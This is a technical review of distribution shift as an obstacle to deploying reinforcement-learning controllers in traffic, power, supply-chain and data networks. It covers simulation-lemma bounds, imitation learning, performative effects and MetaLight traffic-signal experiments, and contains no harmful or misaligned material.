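# Distribution shift as an obstacle to deploying learned controllers in transport, logistics, power and communication networks

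## Learned controllers for networks, and the claim that changing conditions keep them out of service

Roads, power grids, chains of warehouses and data links are networks whose parts pass flows to one another, so a decision at one point changes what happens at others. For example, a green light that clears one street adds traffic to the next. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Network Control via Bi-Level Optimization* (Gammelli, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) treats such systems as one kind of problem, the control of flows on a graph. The amount a node holds at the next time step is its current amount plus inflows, minus outflows, plus or minus what people buy, sell or use up there. Electricity fits this model less neatly than vehicles or parcels do, because it spreads over the available lines according to physical laws, so nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer.

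A controller is the rule that makes such decisions repeatedly. Most operators rely on conventional controllers, which engineers write by hand or derive from an explicit model of the network. A computer fits a learned controller to data or simulated experience, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Learned controllers often beat conventional ones in simulation, yet few run real networks. A common explanation is distribution shift, meaning that conditions in service differ from those in training. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, call it "a main obstacle" to deploying learned traffic signal control.

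### What there is to control, and what controls it now

At a signalised intersection, the controller sets which streams of traffic get a green light and for how long. Movements that have green together form a phase. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004), a pre-timed signal repeats a cycle of fixed length, usually with different plans for different times of day, while an actuated signal lengthens or shortens each green in response to the vehicles it detects. Most American signals also use a standard phase structure that keeps conflicting streams apart. Adaptive systems keep adjusting the timing of coordinated signals as traffic changes. Among state highway districts and local agencies with signals, 36% of the districts and 21% of the agencies used adaptive control, according to a 2023 survey reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's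 *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025). Of the state districts that used it, 86% ran it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections.

High-voltage grids still depend heavily on human operators, who must keep every line below the load at which it overheats, hold voltages in a safe range and match generation to consumption. When a line is overloaded, the best-documented remedy is redispatch, which means changing the output of power stations at some cost (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Operators can also redirect power at almost no cost by switching lines or regrouping the connections inside a substation. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, find more than 65,000 possible configurations for a single substation in their larger test grids, and note that operators now choose among them based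 on past practice. Optimal power flow, the standard mathematical method, computes good settings from a model of the grid but scales badly when these switching choices are included.

Voltage on the local lines that feed homes must stay close to its nominal value, typically within 5%, and fairly simple devices do most of the regulating. *Time Series Simulation of Voltage Regulation Device Control Modes* (Quiroz, Reno and Broderick, 2013) describes transformers that change their setting by a step once the voltage has stayed outside a band for longer than a set delay, and capacitor banks that switch at a threshold or at set times.

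Under the base-stock rule, as given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a warehouse orders its target stock level minus the stock on the shelf or on the way, and never less than zero. With a target of 100 and 70 units on the shelf or on the way, the order is 30. Setting the target is the only part that takes skill. *DeepStock* (2026) describes the replenishment system of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which a learned policy sets the target and the base-stock rule turns it into an order.

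A computer sending data over the internet limits how much it has in transit before it waits for acknowledgements, and this limit is called the congestion window. *RFC 9438*, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, specifies CUBIC, the default rule for setting the window in Linux, Windows and Apple systems. When lost packets or other signs indicate congestion, CUBIC multiplies the window by 0.7 and stores the size W at which the congestion appeared. The window then grows back along the curve C(t − K)³ + W, where t is the time since regrowth began, C is a constant and K is the time it takes to reach W again. Growth is fast at first, nearly stops around W, and then speeds up again to find spare capacity. CUBIC needs no training and has been in use for more than a decade under widely different internet conditions, so a learned replacement has to improve on its record in service as well as on the algorithm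 itself.

### One intersection as a decision problem

A traffic signal controller at the crossing of a north–south and an east–west road might pick a phase every ten seconds. Researchers usually model this task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

The state, s, is everything about the crossing that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of each approaching vehicle, which phase is green and how long it has been green. The observation, o, is the part of the state that reaches the controller, such as a count of vehicles per lane. Many papers on signals use "state" for the counts themselves, which is misleading on a street with broken detectors, though harmless in a simulator with perfect ones. The action, a, is the phase that gets the next green. The reward, r, is a score for each step, often the negative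 of the queue length. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. They account for how many vehicles arrive, how quickly drivers pull away and everything else the controller does not decide, and nobody knows them exactly. The policy, π, is the function from observation to action that training produces.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Later rewards matter because nobody moves for some seconds during each change of phase, so the queue grows before the switch brings any benefit. One popular method estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each trial step, the program nudges its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′),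 which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the policy takes the action with the highest Q. Every estimate therefore depends on which states followed which actions during training. Taschin and colleagues point out that when the transition probabilities change, the old Q values become obsolete and performance degrades.

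The same vocabulary applies to the other networks. In the grid tasks of Marchesini and colleagues, the state includes generator output, consumption and the condition of each line. An action switches a connection or changes a generator's output, and each step lasts five minutes. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and saving money.

### Why training happens somewhere else

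Reinforcement learning (RL) controllers learn by trial and error, which is risky on a live network. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) note that exploration in a live distribution grid could push voltages out of bounds and strain equipment, and that it would take a long time because RL needs very many trials. For communication networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rules out unsafe exploration, and adds that failures are rare, so a controller trained only in live operation would encounter few of them.

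Most training therefore takes place in a simulator, such as SUMO or CityFlow for road traffic, or Grid2Op, which the French grid operator RTE built for power networks. Conditions in service then differ from those in training wherever the simulator is incomplete or inaccurate. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and *L1-DRAC* (2025), a paper on robust adaptive control, counts the distribution shift that a simulator-trained controller meets on a real system as an example of it.

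The alternative is to learn from records. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), all at Amazon, train replenishment policies using only historical information that would be available in practice. Stock control probably suits this approach better than traffic does. Last autumn's demand for umbrellas would have been much the same whatever the warehouse had ordered, so a program can replay it against different orders. (The replay is inaccurate if the umbrellas sold out, because the sales data may omit customers who left empty-handed.) Queues at a traffic signal depend on its timings, so a log shows only the queues that followed the timings actually used.

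### What counts as distribution shift

In ordinary prediction, a model maps inputs X to answers Y, and distribution shift means that the joint distribution of X and Y differs between training and service (P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_service(X, Y)). Training picks the model with the lowest average error under the training distribution, but that model may not be the best one under the service distribution.

Control adds actions and their consequences. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define shift on a single step of interaction, whose joint probability splits into five factors:

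p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, these are the starting state, the controller's observation of it, the action, the next state and the reward. In a shift, at least one of the five mechanisms differs between the two situations. Identifying which ones differ is useful because a broken detector and a snowfall can lengthen the same queue by the same amount, but a technician can repair only the detector.

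Demand has no factor of its own here. Apart from the vehicles present at the start, it enters through the transition probabilities, which is where Taschin and colleagues put the arrival of vehicles. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) likewise holds that shifts in traffic demand "fundamentally alter the underlying environment dynamics". Formally this is right, but it lumps together things that an engineer would want to keep apart. Let q stand for the queues and the signal, and d for the arrivals from outside. If arrivals do not depend on what the signal does, the transition probabilities split again:

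P(q′, d′ | q, d, a) = P(d′ | d) · P(q′ | q, d′, a)

A concert changes the first factor, demand, while icy tarmac changes the second, which is how the junction handles the traffic that arrives. On a network the two factors are only approximately separate, because the upstream signal affects when vehicles arrive and drivers change routes to avoid delays.

Two studies measure how much worse a learned signal controller performs when conditions change, but there is almost no overlap in the conditions they change. Taschin and colleagues vary demand at a simulated intersection, while *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps demand the same in training and testing and varies the other four parts.

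| What changes | At the intersection | In another network |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and starting state | A concert brings most of the traffic in from the east | A promotion triples the orders for one product |
| Dynamics | Drivers leave longer gaps in snow | A supplier needs three weeks to deliver, where it used to need one |
| Observations | A detector fails and a full lane looks empty | A voltage meter drifts |
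| Execution of actions | A countdown delays the new phase, or signal rules forbid the change | Operating rules block the reconnection of a line that has just tripped |
| Objective | The city begins to weigh emissions against delay | A retailer decides that empty shelves cost more than spare stock |

The execution row covers more than the matching factor in Wibowo and colleagues, whose examples are changes in the controller's own software and hardware, such as reduced numerical precision. At an intersection, the row also has to include anything that comes between the controller's command and the signal lamp.

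Any of these changes can be present when the controller goes into service or arise years later, for example when a shopping centre opens nearby. Wibowo and colleagues treat the first case as a difference between training and deployment and the second as a change during operation. A policy trained on logs may also steer the network into states that the old controller never produced, even though the roads, drivers and detectors are unchanged. Many researchers call this shift, but Wibowo and colleagues do not, because no mechanism has changed. For an operator, the wider usage, which covers any difference in the probabilities of situations or outcomes, seems more useful, since the controller faces unfamiliar conditions whether or not a mechanism has changed.

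Statisticians have an older classification, based on the input X and the label Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays fixed. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays fixed. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. A program that detects accidents from speed readings would face label shift in winter if accidents became more frequent but each one still affected the readings in the same way. Taschin and colleagues define label shift differently, with P(Y | X) fixed. Their version is a form of covariate shift, because P(Y) is the sum of P(Y | x)P(x) over all inputs x, so if P(Y | X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only when P(X) does.

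In control, let X be the observation together with the chosen action, and Y what follows. If long queues become more common than in training but nothing else changes, that is covariate shift. Changes in dynamics, execution or objectives are concept shift, because the same observation and action now lead to a different result. A dead detector causes both, because zeros become more common and a zero no longer means an empty lane. Changes in demand can also cause both, and Taschin and colleagues use changing traffic to illustrate each. Label shift has no obvious counterpart in the control problem, though it can affect a predictor that feeds the controller. Taschin and colleagues suggest that more training data, where available, can solve covariate shift. Concept shift is harder to solve because the old data are now misleading, and adding new data to the old is a full remedy only if the observations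 show which conditions hold.

### Three meanings of "a main obstacle"

The sentence about the main obstacle appears in the introduction of Taschin and colleagues' paper, just after the remark that adoption "has not been forthcoming", and they cite nothing to support it. Their experiments measure how travel times worsen in simulation when traffic departs from the training pattern. These results concern performance and do not establish why cities have not installed the controllers. "Main" could mean that people name this obstacle most often, that it reduces performance the most, or that removing it would lead to adoption, and any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

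Researchers name different obstacles to deployment, and only some are clearly distribution shift. Al Rafi and colleagues call the sim-to-real gap "one of the central obstacles" for learned traffic signals. For power systems, *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists safety constraints, the large number of samples that reinforcement learning (RL) needs, and robustness in rare but critical emergencies. Only the last is plainly about shift. *L1-DRAC* describes combining data-driven methods with guarantees of robustness and safety as a significant hurdle. In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote that nobody had ever deployed an RL-based signal controller, and reviewed four challenges: uncertain detection, unreliable communications, compliance and interpretability, and the mix of road users. They don't list distribution shift by name, but uncertain detection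 is a shift in observations if the simulator had perfect detectors, and the mix of road users is arguably a shift in dynamics if the simulator had only cars.

The tally therefore depends on how broadly distribution shift is defined. If it includes all five rows of the table, it covers nearly every technical failure after training, and the claim is close to true by definition. The claim could turn out to be false if the term covers only changes in demand, which is what Taschin and colleagues test. The lists also come from researchers, and the people who buy and run signals may well have different ones.

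Lost performance is easier to measure, provided the comparison is right. Suppose a learned controller achieves an average travel time of 80 seconds in training conditions and 120 seconds under heavier traffic. If a controller trained on the heavier traffic would have achieved 110 seconds, then 30 of the 40 extra seconds come from the traffic being heavier, and the shift loss is 10. The shift loss is J_new(π_new) − J_new(π_old), where J_new(π) is the return of policy π under the new conditions (here, negative average travel time), π_old is the policy in use, and π_new is one trained for those conditions. The comparison should also include the conventional controller. If a fixed-time plan averages 140 seconds in the same traffic, an operator who cared only about average travel time would still prefer the learned controller, despite its shift loss.

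Simulation can hardly show whether agencies would adopt learned controllers if distribution shift were solved. An agency might still lack working detectors, staff who can maintain the system, or a way to explain its decisions after a crash. The survey figures on adaptive signals give some reason for doubt. Those systems generally re-optimise their timings from live traffic data and need no policy trained in a simulator, so this kind of shift should affect them much less. Yet about two thirds of state districts and four fifths of local agencies with signals do not use them. The survey summary gives no reasons, and cost alone might explain it.

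At Alibaba, adoption did follow the removal of obstacles. As of October 2025, its learned policy handled replenishment for every product on its consumer platform. *DeepStock* credits building the base-stock rule into the policy, which made training faster and the orders easier to interpret. The obstacles it describes removing were therefore laborious training and opaque decisions. This is the company's own account, and a retailer that restocks its own warehouses can try a new policy without anyone else's permission.

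## What theory says about shift in a closed loop on a network

In a closed loop, a controller's actions change what it observes next, so a small error in its training conditions can have effects at every later step. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much these effects can change a policy's value, which is its expected return from a given state. The lemma compares the same policy in two versions of a network, such as a traffic simulator and the real streets, whose transition probabilities differ slightly.

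### From a small modelling error to a large bound

The lemma uses the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose a queue clears after a certain action with probability 0.80 in the simulator and 0.79 on the street. The probability that it does not clear also differs by 0.01, so the L1 distance is 0.02. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when the simulator and the street have no possible next state in common.

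Let e be the largest L1 distance over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and R. (A queue penalty can meet this condition after adding a constant, if queue length is capped.) With discount factor γ, no policy can be worth more than R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a proof, which goes as follows when both versions have the same rewards.

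1. Write the policy's value as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. If V is the value on the street and V̂ the value in the simulator, then V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′) and V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′).
2. Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
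3. Bound the sum that contains P − P̂. Since V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), it is never further than R/(2(1 − γ)) from the midpoint of that range. Subtracting the midpoint from V leaves the sum unchanged, because the differences P − P̂ add up to zero. The sum, with its factor γ, is therefore at most γeR/(2(1 − γ)).
4. Let D be the largest difference in value for any state. The other sum is at most γD, so D ≤ γeR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

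D ≤ γeR / (2(1 − γ)²).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and wrong transitions can happen at every step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. For a signal that acts every ten seconds, the effective horizon is 100 seconds at γ = 0.9 and about 17 minutes at γ = 0.99.

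With e = 0.02 and R = 1, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of 100, which is almost uninformative. Errors in the reward are less serious because they change the score of a state but don't send the network into a different one. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), misjudging every reward by 0.02 adds at most 0.02/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 2 out of 100 for γ = 0.99.

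Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overstates the worst case. Its proof allows a further e/2 of the probability to go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the two versions still agree, which after t steps is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. For R = 1 and identical rewards, this gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

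In the example, the bound is 0.83 out of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 for γ = 0.99. No smaller bound holds in general, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this one. In one version of that case, the policy stays in a good state forever and collects a reward of 1 at each step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. A blackout resembles this more than a traffic jam does, because a jam usually clears once demand drops.

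A small bound, such as 0.9 out of 10, is useful because it rules out a collapse for any policy on any network that meets the assumptions. A large bound doesn't predict a large loss, because the lemma leaves out features that help real networks recover, such as spare road capacity. Applying the lemma also requires knowing e, which can be misleadingly large. If a simulator places every car one metre from where it would really be, the L1 distance is 2, although the error may barely affect the controller. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model, instead of taking the error in the worst state. Engineers could therefore put most of their calibration effort into the situations the controller creates.

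The lemma compares one policy's value in two versions, while shift loss compares two policies in the same version, so the lemma does not bound shift loss directly. Lobel and Parr connect the two with a short argument. Moving the best policy for the street to the simulator lowers its value by at most D. The policy trained in the simulator is at least as good there, and moving it to the street lowers its value by at most D again, so the shift loss is at most 2D. With the tighter bound, this limit is 1.65 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, but 99.5 out of 100 for γ = 0.99. The true worst case may be milder, since doubling a tight bound does not necessarily give a tight one.

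### Errors that compound when a controller copies an expert

A learned controller can also face unfamiliar situations when the network hasn't changed. This is a particular risk in imitation learning, where the controller learns to copy an expert, such as a grid operator or an optimisation method that is too slow for live use. The training data contains only situations that the expert's decisions led to. One wrong action can take the controller into a situation outside that data, where it has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

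Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the controller picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the controller's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the probability of at least one mistake during the run is at most Tε, and mistakes can add at most T to the total loss, since each step adds at most 1.

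A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is 0.001, the bound means the controller could lose the equivalent of up to 83 steps a day. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.29 steps a day.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first runs the system, and a program fits a policy to the recorded data. Then the policy runs the system, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The program adds these labeled situations to the data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats. The training data therefore includes situations created by the policy's mistakes and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

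Under certain assumptions, DAgger produces a policy whose total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the enlarged record, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3 and the same ε as before, uTε is 0.86. But if one wrong switching action can black out the grid for the rest of the day, u may be close to T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

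DAgger is also awkward to use on live equipment. *ASkDAgger* (2025) points out that it needs constant input from the teacher and lets a half-trained policy act, which can be unsafe. Control also passes back and forth between expert and policy, and according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) the resulting oscillations make it hard for experts to give useful corrections. Some variants let the expert decide when to intervene. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes others that ask for help only in novel or risky situations. These problems largely disappear in a simulator, because a half-trained policy can do no damage and a program can act as the expert. Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the expert to train a player of Super Mario Bros. But the policy then gets corrections only for situations that the simulator can produce.

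*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that quadratic growth is avoidable even without DAgger. The loss of a program that learns from recordings alone can grow linearly with T if the program measures its error with the logarithmic loss and the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. A candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in one run out of ten has only a 0.9ⁿ chance of matching the expert throughout n recorded runs, however long the runs are. More recordings therefore lower the probability of any mistake in a run. The proof assumes that the same rule applies at every step and that the expert's rule is among the candidates. The second assumption fails if an operator acts on a phone call from a power station and the call is not in the data.

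A generator's output is a continuous quantity, unlike a signal phase or the state of a line switch, so a learned controller will never copy an expert's choice of output exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies. The recordings are not enough to distinguish the two systems used in the proof, and copying the expert from one destabilises the other. In simulations of a system designed to be difficult, taking no action eventually did better than every learned policy they tested.

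Recordings of the expert avoid the problem if they are varied enough and the expert keeps the system stable. Records from a well-run power grid may well lack that variety, because operators work to keep the grid out of unusual states.

### Conditions that change because of the controller

Drivers, customers and suppliers also respond to a controller. If a new signal plan shortens the wait on one street, some drivers who used to avoid it will start using it. Traffic then differs from the training data even if nothing else in the city has changed.

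The economist Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, in the 1970s, that estimates made under one policy may not hold under another. Forecasters at the time predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, government policy and a set of parameters, which they estimated from past data and treated as fixed. They used the same equations to compare policies. But the parameters reflect decisions by people, who take account of the policies they expect, so the parameters can change when policy does. For example, past data seemed to show that governments could raise output by accepting higher inflation. Lucas showed that the same pattern could appear in an economy where permanently higher inflation had no effect on output.

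In a traffic simulator, the share of drivers who take each route is a parameter that can change when the signal controller changes. A simulator can reproduce last year's traffic accurately and still mispredict the effect of a new controller, because the old signals influenced the routes in last year's data. Lucas thought this problem seldom mattered for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly. By the same reasoning, a two-week trial of a signal controller could end before most drivers have changed their habits.

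Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal account of this feedback for machine learning. Each model m has its own data distribution D(m), the one that results from putting m into use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, split the loss of a new model into two parts:

loss of m on D(m) = loss of m on D(old) + [loss of m on D(m) − loss of m on D(old)]

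A test on existing records measures the loss on D(old) and leaves out the term in brackets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it "steering" when a model lowers its loss by changing the data. A signal controller rewarded for short queues at its own crossing could do this by making the crossing so slow that drivers go elsewhere.

The usual response to shift is to retrain on recent data. Suppose a program forecasts the hourly traffic on a street and sets the green time in proportion to the forecast. The street would get 400 vehicles if the forecast were zero, and the extra green time from every two vehicles added to the forecast attracts one more vehicle. A forecast of 600 then brings 700 vehicles. Retraining raises the forecast to 700, which brings 750 vehicles. With further retraining, forecast and traffic both approach 800, where they agree. If every two vehicles added to the forecast attracted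 three more instead of one, the forecast would rise by a larger amount with each retraining until the street was full or the green time took up the whole signal cycle.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most learned controllers.

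Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its deployment produces, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better if deployed instead. At 800 vehicles the forecast is exactly right, but total delay in the city might be lower with a shorter green that keeps some drivers on the ring road.

One answer is to simulate the reactions too, so that they become part of the transition probabilities the controller trains on. Traffic researchers have studied how signals influence route choice since at least 1974, as the references in *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (2023) show. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), simulated drivers choose routes according to congestion and misjudge travel times by 1% to 20%,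 depending on the type of driver. How well such a simulation prepares the controller depends on how realistic these assumptions are.

Other learning systems can also react. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) notes that learning by traffic signals affects learning by drivers and vice versa. This can be beneficial, as on a simulated grid with 32 signals, where travel times and queues fell when both learned. On the internet, a learned rule for sending data might train in competition with CUBIC, which sends less data when it detects congestion. If the learned rule became widely used, it would increasingly compete with copies of itself, which might not cut back as readily.

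In stock control, customers may hardly notice a new replenishment policy unless products run out, but suppliers see every order. A supplier who delivers within a week when orders are steady might need three weeks if a new policy groups the same quantity into large, irregular orders.

### How a local change spreads

On a network, a change in one place can also create unfamiliar conditions for controllers elsewhere. Suppose roadworks reduce the capacity of one crossing, so that two more cars arrive in each 90-second cycle than can leave. A single-lane road 150 metres long leading to that crossing holds about 20 queuing cars, so it fills up in 15 minutes. After that, a green light at the previous crossing has no effect for cars heading that way. The training of the controller there may never have included a blocked exit, although its own crossing works as well as before.

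Orders can grow as they pass along a supply chain. A warehouse that sells 10 units a day might keep a target stock of 100, or ten days of sales. If it sells 12 one day and its controller treats the rise as permanent, the controller raises the target to 120. Under the base-stock rule, the warehouse then orders 32 units, 12 to replace the day's sales and 20 to reach the new target. A 20% rise in sales has more than tripled its order to the supplier. In a power grid, a disturbance spreads almost immediately, because a failed line's load shifts to other lines.

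The simulation lemma can show how much coupling between crossings might matter in the worst case. Take 50 crossings, each with e = 0.02, and assume that chance events at different crossings are independent within a single step. The simulator's next-state probabilities overlap with the street's by at least 99% at each crossing, but the guaranteed overlap for all 50 together is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Let the reward be the average over all crossings, between 0 and 1, and let γ = 0.9. If the crossings and their controllers did not influence one another, Lobel and Parr's bound would apply to each crossing separately, and the average value could change by at most 0.83 out of 10. When they do influence one another, the bound has to be applied to the whole network, and it allows a change of up to 7.8.

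Actual losses should be much smaller on most days. Spare road space, line capacity and stock absorb disturbances before they travel far, so a local change is most likely to spread when the network is close to its limits.

### Harder conditions and outdated settings

Performance near those limits gets worse under any controller. The standard example is a single-server queue, such as a one-lane toll booth, where vehicles arrive at random and service times are exponentially distributed. Let ρ be the load, the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the booth can serve vehicles. In the long run, the number of vehicles present goes from n to n + 1 as often as it goes back, so the probability of n + 1 vehicles is ρ times the probability of n. The mean number of vehicles is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ).

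At 90% load the mean is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Traffic has risen by less than 6%, but the average time at the booth has doubled from 10 service times to 20. This is true whichever controller runs the rest of the network, as long as it does not alter the arrivals at the booth. The results of a learned controller operating nearby signals will look much worse at 95% load, even if all its decisions are still the best available.

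*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) recommends running the same trained agent with and without a shift and counting the difference in its rewards as the impact. At the toll booth, this method would attribute all ten extra vehicles to the effect of the shift on the agent, although the shift loss is zero. Measuring shift loss requires a second policy, trained or designed for the new conditions. If that policy is poor, the measured shift loss will be too small and may even be negative.

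Conventional controllers also have shift losses when their settings are out of date. For example, suppose a fixed-time signal can let 18 vehicles a minute through a crossing, divided between two roads. If each road is roughly modelled as a single-server queue, the mean number of vehicles on it is a/(c − a), where a is the number arriving per minute and c is the road's share of the capacity. With 12 arrivals a minute from north and south and 3 from east and west, the best division is 14 and 4, which gives an average of 9 vehicles across both roads. If east–west arrivals rise to 3.5, the old plan gives an average of 13 vehicles, while the best new plan, about 13.6 and 4.4, gives 11.4. Of the four extra vehicles under the old plan, 2.4 are due to heavier traffic and 1.6 are shift loss from keeping that plan.

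An actuated signal that lengthened the east–west green as more vehicles arrived would probably lose less, and so would a learned controller whose training included such traffic. The result of an experiment can therefore depend on the baseline. Under new conditions, a learned controller looks good compared with an old fixed-time plan, but it looks bad compared with a plan that engineers have just retuned unless they retrain the learned controller too.

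## Simulation experiments on traffic signals under measured shift

Many studies of learned traffic signals test a controller on the same traffic used to train it. Taschin and colleagues instead changed the traffic by known amounts and trained a separate controller for each new pattern, so readers can estimate shift loss from their results. The experiments cover one simulated intersection and one adaptation method, MetaLight.

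### How MetaLight adapts a signal controller

In *MetaLight*, Zang, Yao and colleagues (2020) wanted a controller that could start work at a new crossing without long training there. They used meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few further updates adapt it to a new task. Each task is a particular crossing with a particular pattern of traffic.

The controller is a neural network named FRAP++. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from giving green to phase a, by comparing the demand for each phase with the demand for the others. It averages demand over the lanes that a phase serves, so the same parameters work at crossings with different numbers of lanes. The reward is the negative of the queue length.

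Training looks for a good set of starting parameters, θ₀, by alternating two steps:

1. For each of several training scenarios, the program makes a copy of θ₀ and lets it run the signal. After every ten seconds of simulated traffic, it adjusts the copy slightly to reduce the error L in its Q estimates, which is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The adjustment is θ ← θ − α∇L, where the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest and α sets the size of the step.
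2. After ten of these adjustments, the program measures the errors of the adjusted copies on fresh samples from all the scenarios, and moves θ₀ in the direction that reduces their sum.

So θ₀ doesn't have to control any particular crossing well, as long as it does well after some adjustment. At a new crossing, the program starts from θ₀ and repeats only the first step.

Zang and colleagues compared MetaLight with three other ways of setting the network's starting parameters: choosing them at random, copying them from a controller trained at another crossing, and learning them with an older, general meta-learning method. Compared with the best of the three, MetaLight shortened travel times by an average of 5.5% at crossings with familiar phase arrangements and 22.6% at crossings with unfamiliar ones. These results show that MetaLight provides a good starting point, but the study did not measure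 how far the adapted controller falls short of one fully trained for the crossing, which Taschin and colleagues set out to do.

### Measuring the distance between two traffic patterns

To say how far the test traffic is from the training traffic, Taschin and colleagues use the share of vehicles that make each of eight movements, such as turning left from the north. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

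D = Σ P_train(i) · ln[P_train(i) / P_test(i)],

where the sum runs over the eight movements. It is zero if all the shares are the same and positive otherwise. The table applies it to their counts from a crossing in Orem, Utah, with the morning peak as training traffic and the evening peak as test traffic.

| Movement | Morning, 8–9 | Evening, 5–6 | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (3.6%) | 93 (4.7%) | −0.009 |
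| 2 | 218 (17.6%) | 304 (15.4%) | 0.024 |
| 3 | 58 (4.7%) | 87 (4.4%) | 0.003 |
| 4 | 290 (23.5%) | 446 (22.6%) | 0.009 |
| 5 | 30 (2.4%) | 89 (4.5%) | −0.015 |
| 6 | 476 (38.5%) | 358 (18.1%) | 0.290 |
| 7 | 54 (4.4%) | 107 (5.4%) | −0.009 |
| 8 | 65 (5.3%) | 489 (24.8%) | −0.082 |
| Total | 1,236 | 1,973 | 0.21 |

Most of the result comes from movement 6, whose share falls from 0.385 to 0.181, giving a term of 0.385 × ln(0.385/0.181) = 0.29. The share of movement 8 grows almost fivefold, but its term is small because the formula weights each movement by its share in training. Swapping the two periods gives 0.27, so the distance depends on which period the controller trained on.

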